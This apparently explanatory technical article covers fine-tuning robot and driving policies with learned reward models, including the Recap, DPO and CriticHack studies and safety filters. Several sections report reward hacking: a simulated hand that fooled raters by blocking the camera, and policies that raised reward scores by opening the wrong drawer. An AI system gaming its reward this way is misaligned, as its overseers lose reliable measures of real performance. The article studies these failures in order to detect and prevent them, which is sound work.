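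A dense reward can also encourage a robot not to finish its task. If the robot received 0.9 at every step for holding a bowl just above the table, it could collect more reward by waiting than by putting the bowl down. Liang and colleagues prevented this by subtracting 1 from Robometer's progress score at every step before success. Waiting above the table then gives −0.1 per step, so the robot gets a higher total reward by finishing sooner.

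For the two-stage task, they added −2 to the progress score at each step of the first stage and −1 at each step of the second. Progress scores lie between 0 and 1, so a first-stage step earns between −2 and −1, and a second-stage step between −1 and 0. Moving to the second stage is therefore never worse than staying in the first, even if the progress scores are wrong. This doesn't protect against a false success, which ends the stage and stops the penalties.

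### Learning from stored recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on existing recordings. Training requires no new attempts by the robot, so it causes no wear or accidents. But the robot can't test motions that nobody recorded, and any mistake in the new policy shows up only when the robot first uses it.

Liang and colleagues used Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates the advantage A of each recorded action and trains the policy to copy that action with a weight of exp(A/β), the same factor as in the solution above. Because the policy only copies recorded actions, it stays close to the data.

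Robometer tested its rewards for policy training on an SO-101 arm, using two datasets. One had 30 successes and 45 failures at putting bread in an oven. The other had 20 successes and 15 failures on each of three tasks in a cluttered scene, including the test task of putting a red bowl on a blue plate. On average, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative, which was either RoboReward or a sparse reward.

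Robometer worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest value tested. At 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.5% of its value, so a sparse reward at the end of a long attempt has almost no effect on the early steps. At 0.99 it counts for 61%, but the value estimates then depend on distant events and become noisier. A dense reward gives the policy feedback soon after each action, so engineers can use the lower factor.

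Filtering is simpler. Engineers score the recordings, keep the best ones and train the policy to copy them. If they keep a fraction f, each kept recording becomes 1/f times as common in the training data, and the KL divergence from the original data is ln(1/f). For example, if they keep the best quarter, the divergence is 1.39 nats, and a failure that the scorer overrated becomes at most four times as common.

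Liang and colleagues also tried filtering on 50 unlabeled recordings of a two-armed robot doing five tasks in random order. Their software cut the recordings into 615 segments. For each instruction, it selected 100 segments, either by how steadily Robometer's score rose or by comparing segments in pairs. They fine-tuned π0.5 on those segments. On two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a red drawer, the policies succeeded 4.5 times as often on average as those trained with the best alternative filter.

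The other filters often found segments of the right task, but more of them were failed or clumsy attempts. Policies trained on segments chosen by SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, often learned to reach for the drawer without opening it. A filter for training data therefore has to recognise the task and judge how well the robot performed it.

### Physical Intelligence: corrections and value estimates

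Filtering discards failed attempts, which contain information about what to avoid. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, instead trains on all attempts with a method called Recap. Amin and colleagues describe the resulting model, π*0.6.

Physical Intelligence explains the main difficulty with an espresso machine. If a robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle, it may struggle to insert it later. The failure appears at the insertion, but the mistake was the grasp. Recap locates such mistakes with a value function, a network that predicts how good the current situation is:

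1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. The value function learns to predict the total future reward, with −1 for each step and a large penalty for failure. For an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps left.
3. The software calculates each action's advantage from the change in these predictions.
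4. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions. Its input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise.
5. When the robot works, its input includes "Advantage: positive", so it produces the better kind of action.

Suppose the value function predicts −100 before a grasp and −80 ten steps later. The advantage is −10 + (−80) − (−100) = +10, because the robot got 20 steps closer to the end in 10 steps. If the grasp is bad and the prediction falls to −150, the advantage is −60, so the grasp gets the negative label even though the insertion hasn't failed yet.

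Corrections always get the positive label, which assumes the operator's action was good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts intervene inconsistently and can't easily improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly for large mistakes and let the robot improve the details through its own attempts.

The threshold replaces β as the main control on how far the policy moves. A higher threshold gives fewer actions the positive label, so the robot imitates a more select group. The policy can also exaggerate the difference between its behaviour with and without the label, but Amin and colleagues warn that strong exaggeration leads to aggressive movements. They retrain from the original pretrained model in each round, instead of from the latest one, which prevents small changes from accumulating.

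Compared with the same model after ordinary training on demonstrations of the task, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and it roughly halved the failure rate. In one session the robot made espresso for 13 hours. The method needed much more data than the DSRL experiments, though the tasks were also much harder:

- For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections. Successes per hour rose by 50%.
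- For assembling cardboard boxes, they collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. Successes per hour fell after the first round, but by the end of the second they had doubled.
- For folding one shirt with the collar facing up, they collected 600 attempts in each of two rounds, again without corrections. The policy then succeeded 97% of the time.

The researchers also trained policies on the same T-shirt and shorts data with two established methods. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies good actions more strongly and largely ignores bad ones, produced policies that succeeded reasonably often but were slow. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, was stable only when each update was very small, and it performed poorly. The comparison supports using the failed attempts, but it covers only one task. People still had to label the outcomes, make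 the corrections and reset the scene.

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a follow-up method that adds a compact "RL token" to its VLA models. The company says this allows fast online learning of precise tasks from a few hours of data. Its latest numbered model is π0.7, from April 2026. Since October, customers have been able to upload data and fine-tune the company's models through a test version of its online service.

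### Preference training for driving

Trial and error on public roads is too dangerous, so driving researchers often fine-tune on recorded scenes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model during training. It rearranges the solution of the KL objective, treating a whole trajectory as one action, so that the trajectory's score becomes

r = β ln( π / π_ref ) + constant.

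The constant is the same for every trajectory in a scene, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two of them. For a preferred trajectory w and a rejected trajectory l, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β ln( π(w)/π_ref(w) ) − β ln( π(l)/π_ref(l) ) ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before training, the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Suppose the preferred trajectory's probability rises from 10% to 20% while the rejected one's falls from 10% to 5%. With β = 1, the loss drops to 0.22, but with β = 0.1 it drops only to 0.63. A small β therefore keeps pushing the policy away from the original for longer.

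In *VL-DPO* (2026), Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, several of them from Waymo, used Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of human raters. Their driving model generates 12 trajectories for a scene. Gemini receives recent camera images and top-down drawings of the trajectories, analyzes the hazards and picks the best trajectory. Pairing this choice with each of the other 11 gives 11 comparisons. These are used only in training, so the car doesn't need Gemini to drive.

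They fine-tuned on 2,037 scenes from Waymo's dataset and tested on 479. The error is the average distance from the raters' favourite trajectory over five seconds:

| Training | Rater feedback score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's preferences only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Copying the raters' favourite trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Copying plus human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
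| Copying plus Gemini's preferences | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Copying the raters' favourite trajectory accounts for nearly two thirds of the total improvement in score. Gemini's comparisons raised the score more than human ones did, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because there were more of them per scene. But human comparisons led to smaller errors, so it isn't clear which version would drive better. All of these results are open-loop.

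Training on Gemini's preferences alone raised the score slightly but made the error worse. One likely reason is that DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred trajectory's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. If the preferred trajectory's probability falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one's falls from 10% to 1%, the loss at β = 1 is 0.18, which is lower than in the earlier example, where the preferred trajectory became twice as likely. The lost probability goes to other trajectories, which may be worse than either. Training the policy to copy a good trajectory at the same time keeps that trajectory's probability high.

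Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also combine two losses in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. They write that preference training alone is prone to instability and "distribution drift", so they add a second loss that trains the model to predict the reward of every candidate. This gives the model a denser training signal.

Their planner, EMPlan, adjusts 256 standard trajectories to fit each scene. The reward combines similarity to human driving, S, with the NAVSIM sub-scores:

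R = 0.1 ln S + 0.5 ln NC + 0.5 ln DAC + ln( (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12 ).

The logarithms prevent good progress from making up for a likely collision. If NC is 0.1, R is at most −1.15, even if everything else is perfect.

For preference training, Chen and colleagues keep the quarter of trajectories closest to the human driver's. A trajectory is desirable if its reward is above −0.6 and undesirable if it is below −1.0. They use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which doesn't need pairs because it compares each trajectory with a reference point. The software calculates how much each trajectory's log-probability has changed since the start of fine-tuning. The reference point is the average change among trajectories between the two thresholds. Training pushes the change above the reference point for desirable trajectories and below it for undesirable ones.

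This raised the planner's NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6. When the extra loss used the separate sub-scores instead of the combined reward, the score was 89.0. Chen and colleagues didn't report results for either loss alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much preference training contributed or how unstable it would have been on its own.

### Deciding when to stop

Most of these teams set the length of training in advance. Lee and colleagues chose 6,000 steps, and Physical Intelligence chose two rounds. A fixed limit is simple, but the best stopping point depends on what the engineers want. In the T-shirt task, success passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. In the box task, an engineer who stopped when performance first fell would have missed the later improvement.

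Because of overoptimisation, the reward model's score is a poor guide to how well the policy performs. Engineers need to test the policy at intervals and have a person or an independent sensor judge the result. These tests require more trials as the policy improves. Twenty trials can easily distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 85%, but reliably telling 85% from 95% takes about 140 trials of each policy. For the bowl task, those trials could take longer than the 45 minutes of training.

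## How a rising score can hide worse behaviour, and how to test for it

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so it appeared on screen to be holding the object. Raters preferred these clips, the reward model learned that preference, and training made the behaviour more common. The mistake was in the raters' answers, which the reward model may have predicted accurately.

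The team added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, and point out that the raters saw the scene from only one viewpoint. They argue that when human judgement is the reward, training can change what the person sees instead of teaching the intended skill.

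### Overoptimisation

The hand never learned to grasp. In more typical cases of overoptimisation, the learned score and real performance rise together at first, then performance falls while the score keeps rising.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising an imperfect reward eventually lowers the true reward in small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid. They gave each problem a true reward and a series of imperfect versions of it, then optimised the imperfect versions with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so optimising an imperfect reward often doesn't cause this fall, at least in problems this simple.

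One cause of the fall in true reward is that the policy moves away from the behaviour on which the reward model was accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a toy problem where the policy chooses two numbers. The reward model ranked the initial policy's choices accurately, but its accuracy dropped as the policy changed, and the true reward began to fall. Retraining the reward model to be accurate near the current policy let training continue, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible.

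### Rewards for unfinished tasks

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to put a nut on a peg. The only reward came from a general vision-language model, which was given the video and asked whether the task was done. In five training runs the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model's answer was often yes when the arm had only picked up the nut.

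Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction that the vision-language model receives and leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. The software takes a few successful demonstrations, usually three, and cuts each one off at every time step. This produces many clips of unfinished and finished tasks with known labels.
2. A second vision-language model looks at clips that the first one labelled wrongly and proposes a new instruction.
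3. The software keeps the new instruction if it raises TNR + 0.01 × TPR. TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, and runs the whole search ten times from different starting points.

Repeated searches are necessary because a model that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and once a search finds an instruction that makes the model do this, it rarely moves on to a better one.

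For a task in which the arm moves a can, the model accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips with the original instruction and none with the new one. However, the share of finished clips it accepted fell from 100% to 68.8%. This is usually a good trade, since a missed success only wastes an example. But these figures come from the same clips that guided the search. Those clips all come from successful demonstrations, so the figures don't show how the model would judge a mistake that no demonstrator made.

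Training a real robot is a better test. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a Franka arm to put a lid on a pot and averaged the results of three training runs. After about 100 attempts, the policy trained with the new instruction had a success rate 20% higher than the one trained with the original. It did about as well as a policy trained with the team's hand-written success test.

*RARM* (2026) reduces false positives by matching the robot's attempt to a single successful demonstration and rewarding only forward progress that it can match with confidence.

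### Comparing predicted and real success

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses failures by comparing the highest progress a reward model reported with the highest progress the robot made. If the reported progress is high and the real progress is low, the policy has exploited an error in the reward, which the paper calls reward hacking. If both are low, the reward gave the policy too little guidance.

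Researchers compared reward models by training robots from scratch on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general models from 2025, supplied the reward, most failures were reward hacking. Failures with the researchers' own reward model, SOLE-R1, were more often due to weak guidance. A version of SOLE-R1 trained only on expert videos led to much more reward hacking because it gave too much credit for scenes that merely looked close to the goal.

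An error in the reward can also ruin a policy that partly works. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, November 2026) reports results for the π0 policy on a Franka arm that had to stack cups. The policy succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, but in only 1 of 20 after it was steered with DSRL and rewards from the standard Robometer (p = 0.008), even though the reward also included a person's label for success. In one example from the test videos, Robometer put progress at about 50% before any cup had moved, because some of the cups were already stacked.

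Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then retrained Robometer on five or ten recordings per task from one source, most of them failures. Average success on three tasks rose from 40% with the standard Robometer to 60–73%, depending on the source. Even videos of people acting out failures with their own hands helped.

Anyone who counted successes would have noticed the problem with the cups. Luo and colleagues found a failure that this count doesn't reveal.

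### CriticHack: more successes and more wrong drawers

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion policy to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet. Each training run lasted 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and the reward was Robometer's probability of success at the end of each attempt. They tested every policy 512 times and judged each attempt from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer never received. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if it missed the 54-millimetre mark for success and pulled the upper drawer, which started partly open, more than 20 millimetres further out. They classed all remaining failures as "other".

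Before training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. These are the average changes, in percentage points:

| Reward during training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The bottom row is the control, which used the same initial policy, training method and number of attempts but took its reward from the simulator's measurement. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control (p = 0.008), and the reward must have caused that difference. Successes and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. An engineer who checked only the success rate would have seen it rise from about 17% to 27% and concluded that the training had worked.

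Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different initial policy and compared each test attempt before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts went from other failures to successes, and 189 went from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 went from successes to wrong-object failures, and 50 went from wrong-object failures to successes. Training mostly replaced attempts that achieved nothing with either successes or wrong-object failures.

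They also ran policies from the first experiment on a real Franka arm, without further training. Each row of this table covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training with Robometer, the real arm opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The rate of wrong-object failures differed by 14.2 percentage points between the two rewards, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The evidence that success rose is weaker, because the increase from 10.8% to 17.5% could be due to chance.

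### Why the accuracy figure looked good

Engineers often measure a reward model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall but only 0.539, close to chance, when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

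The overall figure is an average over both kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, and Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was .914. The average is therefore

0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850.

In most failed attempts, the robot never opened a drawer, and Robometer could easily distinguish these from successes. These many easy cases hid its poor results on the hard ones.

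Luo and colleagues then scored the same videos with different instructions. When they changed the instruction to picking up a cup, the average score of the successful drawer openings fell from .68 to .01, so Robometer's scores clearly depend on the type of task. But when they changed it to opening the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged .75, while those that had opened the top one averaged .60. The scores depended on whether a drawer had opened, but largely not on whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. They recommend training reward models on examples of the same action applied to a different object in the same scene.

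### Which outcomes training makes more common

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each motion's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the motion's score. Luo and colleagues call this an exponential tilt, and it predicts which outcomes will become more likely.

Here is a simplified calculation for the first drawer experiment. It treats every attempt in a group as if it had the group's average score, and sets 1/β to 2:

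| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(2 × score) | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

The final column divides each product by their total, 2.08. Successes have a higher average score than wrong-object failures, but both become more common because both score higher on average than attempts overall, which average .32 here.

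The rule is exact for weak optimisation: an outcome's share starts to grow if its average score is above the overall average, and starts to shrink if it is below. Luo and colleagues also did the full calculation with each attempt's own score, choosing β to match the rise in score that training produced. They predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the average increases over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The calculation may have underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures because it only changes how often the policy makes its existing motions, whereas fine-tuning can also create new ones.

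Stronger optimisation can turn this pattern into ordinary overoptimisation. In the experiment with the different initial policy, wrong-object failures scored .70 on average and successes .63. The same simplified calculation then gives:

| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 59% |
| 30 | 15% | 85% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both replace low-scoring failures. When few low-scoring failures remain, wrong-object failures start to replace successes, and the success rate falls below where it started.

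Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs for a frozen policy. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from .30 to .79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A policy trained on the simulator's measurement in the same setting succeeded 54 times, so the robot could do the task.

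Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 restricted settings, which covered two tasks and two reward models. They increased in all five drawer runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, an older model that compares images with text.

### A check before training

Because the rule uses only the initial policy's behaviour, engineers can apply it before they train anything. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

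1. Run the initial policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels. On a real robot, a person can label the attempts by watching videos, which is practical for a few hundred attempts but laborious for every attempt in training.

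The difficult part is deciding which attempts a wrong-object failure could replace. On the drawer task it could replace any attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. Luo and colleagues' other task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, not its colour. Training could therefore shift its choice from one position to the other, replacing correct stacks with wrong ones or the reverse, so the comparison is with the correct stacks.

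Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. The check therefore predicted trouble when the decoy was almost the same red as the target and was in the second position, but not when the two cubes swapped places. It also predicted no trouble when training mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one, which Robometer could tell apart from the target more easily.

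These are all nine predictions. "Corrected Robometer" is a repaired version of the reward, explained below:

| Task and reward | Score of wrong-object failures | Score of the attempts they could replace | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
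| Drawer, different initial policy, Robometer | .70 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, corrected Robometer | .19 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys in second position | .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, corrected Robometer | .01 | .55 | No | 20% → 0% |

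All nine predictions were right. The rise from 14% to 16% counts as no increase because training on the simulator's measurement led to the same change. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. The other two were about the drawer experiments with the standard Robometer reward, which they had already run.

If each of the seven had been a coin toss, the chance of getting them all right would be less than 1%. But the nine studies cover only two tasks and share most of their methods, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated tests would be. The choice of comparison also matters. If Luo and colleagues had used the overall average for stacking, the check would have raised two false alarms, because wrong stacks scored above that average in both placements where Robometer training removed them.

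The check also requires engineers to name the failure in advance. The four steps test for wrong-object failures, and would miss a robot that opened the right drawer but damaged the handle unless engineers had labelled that outcome separately.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

A wrong-object failure scores well because something in the scene has moved as the instruction describes. Luo and colleagues' repair hides that movement from the reward model:

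1. After an attempt, the software restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames that Robometer will see.
2. It puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it was at the start. For the drawer task, these are the upper and lower drawers.
3. It renders the frames again and sends them to Robometer with the original instruction.

If the robot pulled only the upper drawer, the new frames show a moving arm and that drawer still in its starting position, so Robometer tends to give a low score. The method needs no labels or retraining of the reward model.

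On the drawer task, training with the corrected reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points across three runs, about the same as training on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, training with the corrected reward led to no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation with the corrected reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with the standard Robometer. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

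Luo and colleagues also tested rendering the frames a second time without moving the objects back. This didn't help, and three stacking runs ended with 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, failed because it withheld reward from nearly every success. In 85 of its 88 successes on the drawer task, the initial policy had nudged another drawer. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

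The repair needs a simulator that records the position of every object and can redraw the scene, so it can't correct rewards for training on a real robot in an ordinary kitchen. The repair also hides side effects. If the arm knocked over a vase while opening the right drawer, the new frames would show the vase still standing.

Engineers can use labels to change the reward without redrawing anything. Luo and colleagues trained a logistic classifier, a simple statistical model, on 384 labelled drawer attempts to predict success. Six training runs that started from the different initial policy and used the classifier's prediction as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But the classifier works for only one task, and some of its training examples came from policies the team had already optimised.

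The real-robot evidence covers one drawer task, on a cabinet built to match the simulation, with three training runs per reward. Each policy was trained for a single task. Whether a general VLA model would show the same effect is an open question, although the rule does not depend on the type of policy.

### Does a more accurate reward model prevent this?

Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high regret after optimisation. For example, suppose a policy makes a harmful motion once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores that motion 1 instead of 0 but scores every other motion correctly. The model's mean absolute error over those attempts is only 0.001. If no other motion scores as high, a policy that maximises the score will make the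 harmful motion every time.

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained with it. This tendency is compatible with the result by Fluri and colleagues, which shows that an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a successful policy. The CriticHack results fit both findings, since training on Robometer did raise success.

Other evidence suggests that a reward model's accuracy predicts performance well only if the test resembles the actual use. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested reward models on 250 recordings from two policies other than the one they trained, and the results only loosely predicted success after training. With language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on a general benchmark predicted the trained model's performance much less well than accuracy on examples from the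 training task. *RewardBench 2* (2025), another language-model benchmark, strongly predicts results for best-of-N selection, but fine-tuning results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. TOAD's collapse with a poor scorer is a similar case from driving, because that scorer had worked well in its own planner.

Engineers should therefore measure a reward model's accuracy on attempts by the policy they plan to train, and separately for each important kind of failure. Across the restricted drawer settings with Robometer, the AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures correlated at .10 with the later change in wrong-object failures. The gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average correlated with that change at .80.

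### What an ensemble of reward models can fix

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or median, or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. If one model scores a motion too highly by chance, the other models' scores can offset the error.

The benefit depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of K models has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

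σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

If the errors are independent, five models reduce the standard deviation σ from 0.2 to 0.09. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it only to 0.15, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.14.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with language models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but for two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. Ensembles of five models produced better results than single models, especially if each member had its own pretraining run.

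Each Bradley-Terry model's scores can be offset by a different constant, so a median or minimum across models is meaningless without an adjustment. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the scores centred near zero.

Ensembles didn't remove mistakes that all the members shared. Policies trained to write better summaries, for instance, still wrote ones that were too long. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement between members reveals only the errors that differ between them, so it gives no warning of shared errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that models fine-tuned from the same base model may develop correlated errors.

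This concern applies to robots because Robometer and RoboReward-8B both started from Qwen3-VL models. On the initial policy's drawer attempts, the average of their scores would be about .80 for successes, .78 for wrong-object failures and .56 overall. Luo and colleagues' check would still predict an increase in wrong-object failures. An ensemble would need at least one member that reliably distinguishes the drawers, and a way of combining scores that allows that member's score to override the others.

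### What early stopping can fix

Stopping early helps when performance rises and then falls, but only if someone measures real performance or can predict the turning point. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, given a limit on how much the imperfect reward differs from the true one. The rule is cautious, and in their small test problems it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average. To use it on a robot, engineers would also have to know the limit on the difference between the two rewards, which is hard to estimate for a reward model that takes video as input.

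On the drawer task there was no good moment to stop. These are the average changes over five Robometer runs from the different initial policy, in percentage points:

| Training round | KL divergence per decision (nats) | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Successes and wrong-object failures both increased from the start. Stopping at round 10 would have prevented most of the additional failures, but also most of the additional successes. A stronger KL penalty has the same drawback because it slows both increases without correcting the score.

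A limit on KL divergence wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In the experiments with the first initial policy, training with Robometer moved the policies 2.46 nats per decision from where they started, and training with the simulator's measurement moved them 2.33 nats. Only the policies trained with Robometer became much more likely to open the wrong drawer.

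## Limits and checks that do not depend on the score

A robot can close a drawer it opened by mistake, but nothing can undo a crushed hand or a collision with a cyclist. If a reward model overrates a dangerous motion, that motion may injure someone before engineers can retrain the model.

Serious harm is also rare, so the training data contains few examples of it. If a child runs into the road in one of every 100,000 recorded scenes, a million scenes include about ten such cases, and getting all ten wrong would hardly change a scorer's average accuracy.

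### How a weighted score trades risk for progress

Even a scorer that estimates risk perfectly can pick a dangerous motion if its formula adds risk and progress together. Suppose a car is behind a parked van and scores each plan as

score = progress − w × probability of a collision,

with w = 100. Waiting gives a progress of 0.80 and no risk. Pulling out gives a progress of 0.90 and a 1 in 2,000 risk of a collision, so it scores 0.90 − 100 × 0.0005 = 0.85, and the car pulls out. If a fleet makes this choice a million times, it will have about 500 collisions. A million choices is realistic for a fleet as large as Waymo's.

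A larger penalty lowers the highest risk the car will accept but never brings it to zero. With w = 1,000, pulling out scores 0.40 and the car waits. But if the risk is 1 in 20,000, pulling out scores 0.85 again, so the car pulls out, and a million such choices lead to about 50 collisions. In this example, the car accepts any risk below 0.1/w.

If the scorer predicts probabilities, a small predicted risk of a collision lowers the total score only slightly, even when the formula multiplies the terms, as NAVSIM's does.

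### Penalties and hard constraints

With a hard constraint, the software first discards every plan that breaks a fixed limit, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian. It then picks the highest-scoring plan from the rest, so extra progress can't make up for a violation. On a narrow street every plan may break the limit, so the car also needs a safe fallback.

Reinforcement learning researchers use several rules between a penalty and an absolute ban:

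| Rule | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise E[reward] − w E[cost] | Any risk that brings enough reward |
| Limit on expected cost | E[cost] ≤ d | Failures, if the average cost stays within d |
| Chance constraint | P(failure) ≤ δ | Failures in up to a fraction δ of attempts |
| Zero-failure constraint | P(failure) = 0 | No failures |

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) limit expected cost in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. They argue that keeping the cost separate from the reward stops a policy from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. The limit works only for harms that the engineers included in the cost.

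*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that a limit on expected cost still permits rare catastrophes. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, the limit allows one crash in every 100 attempts. The paper requires zero failures instead. On a physical machine, though, a guarantee of zero failures holds only if its assumptions are correct, such as how hard the brakes can work.

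### Speed, separation and force limits

Engineers usually enforce a hard constraint with a safety filter, which works between the policy and the motors:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter reads the machine's position and speed, and the positions of nearby people and objects.
3. It checks whether the command would break a limit.
4. It passes on a safe command unchanged. It replaces an unsafe one, either with the closest safe command or with a stop.

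The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that such a filter is independent of the policy. The same filter can therefore work with a policy trained on a good or bad reward model.

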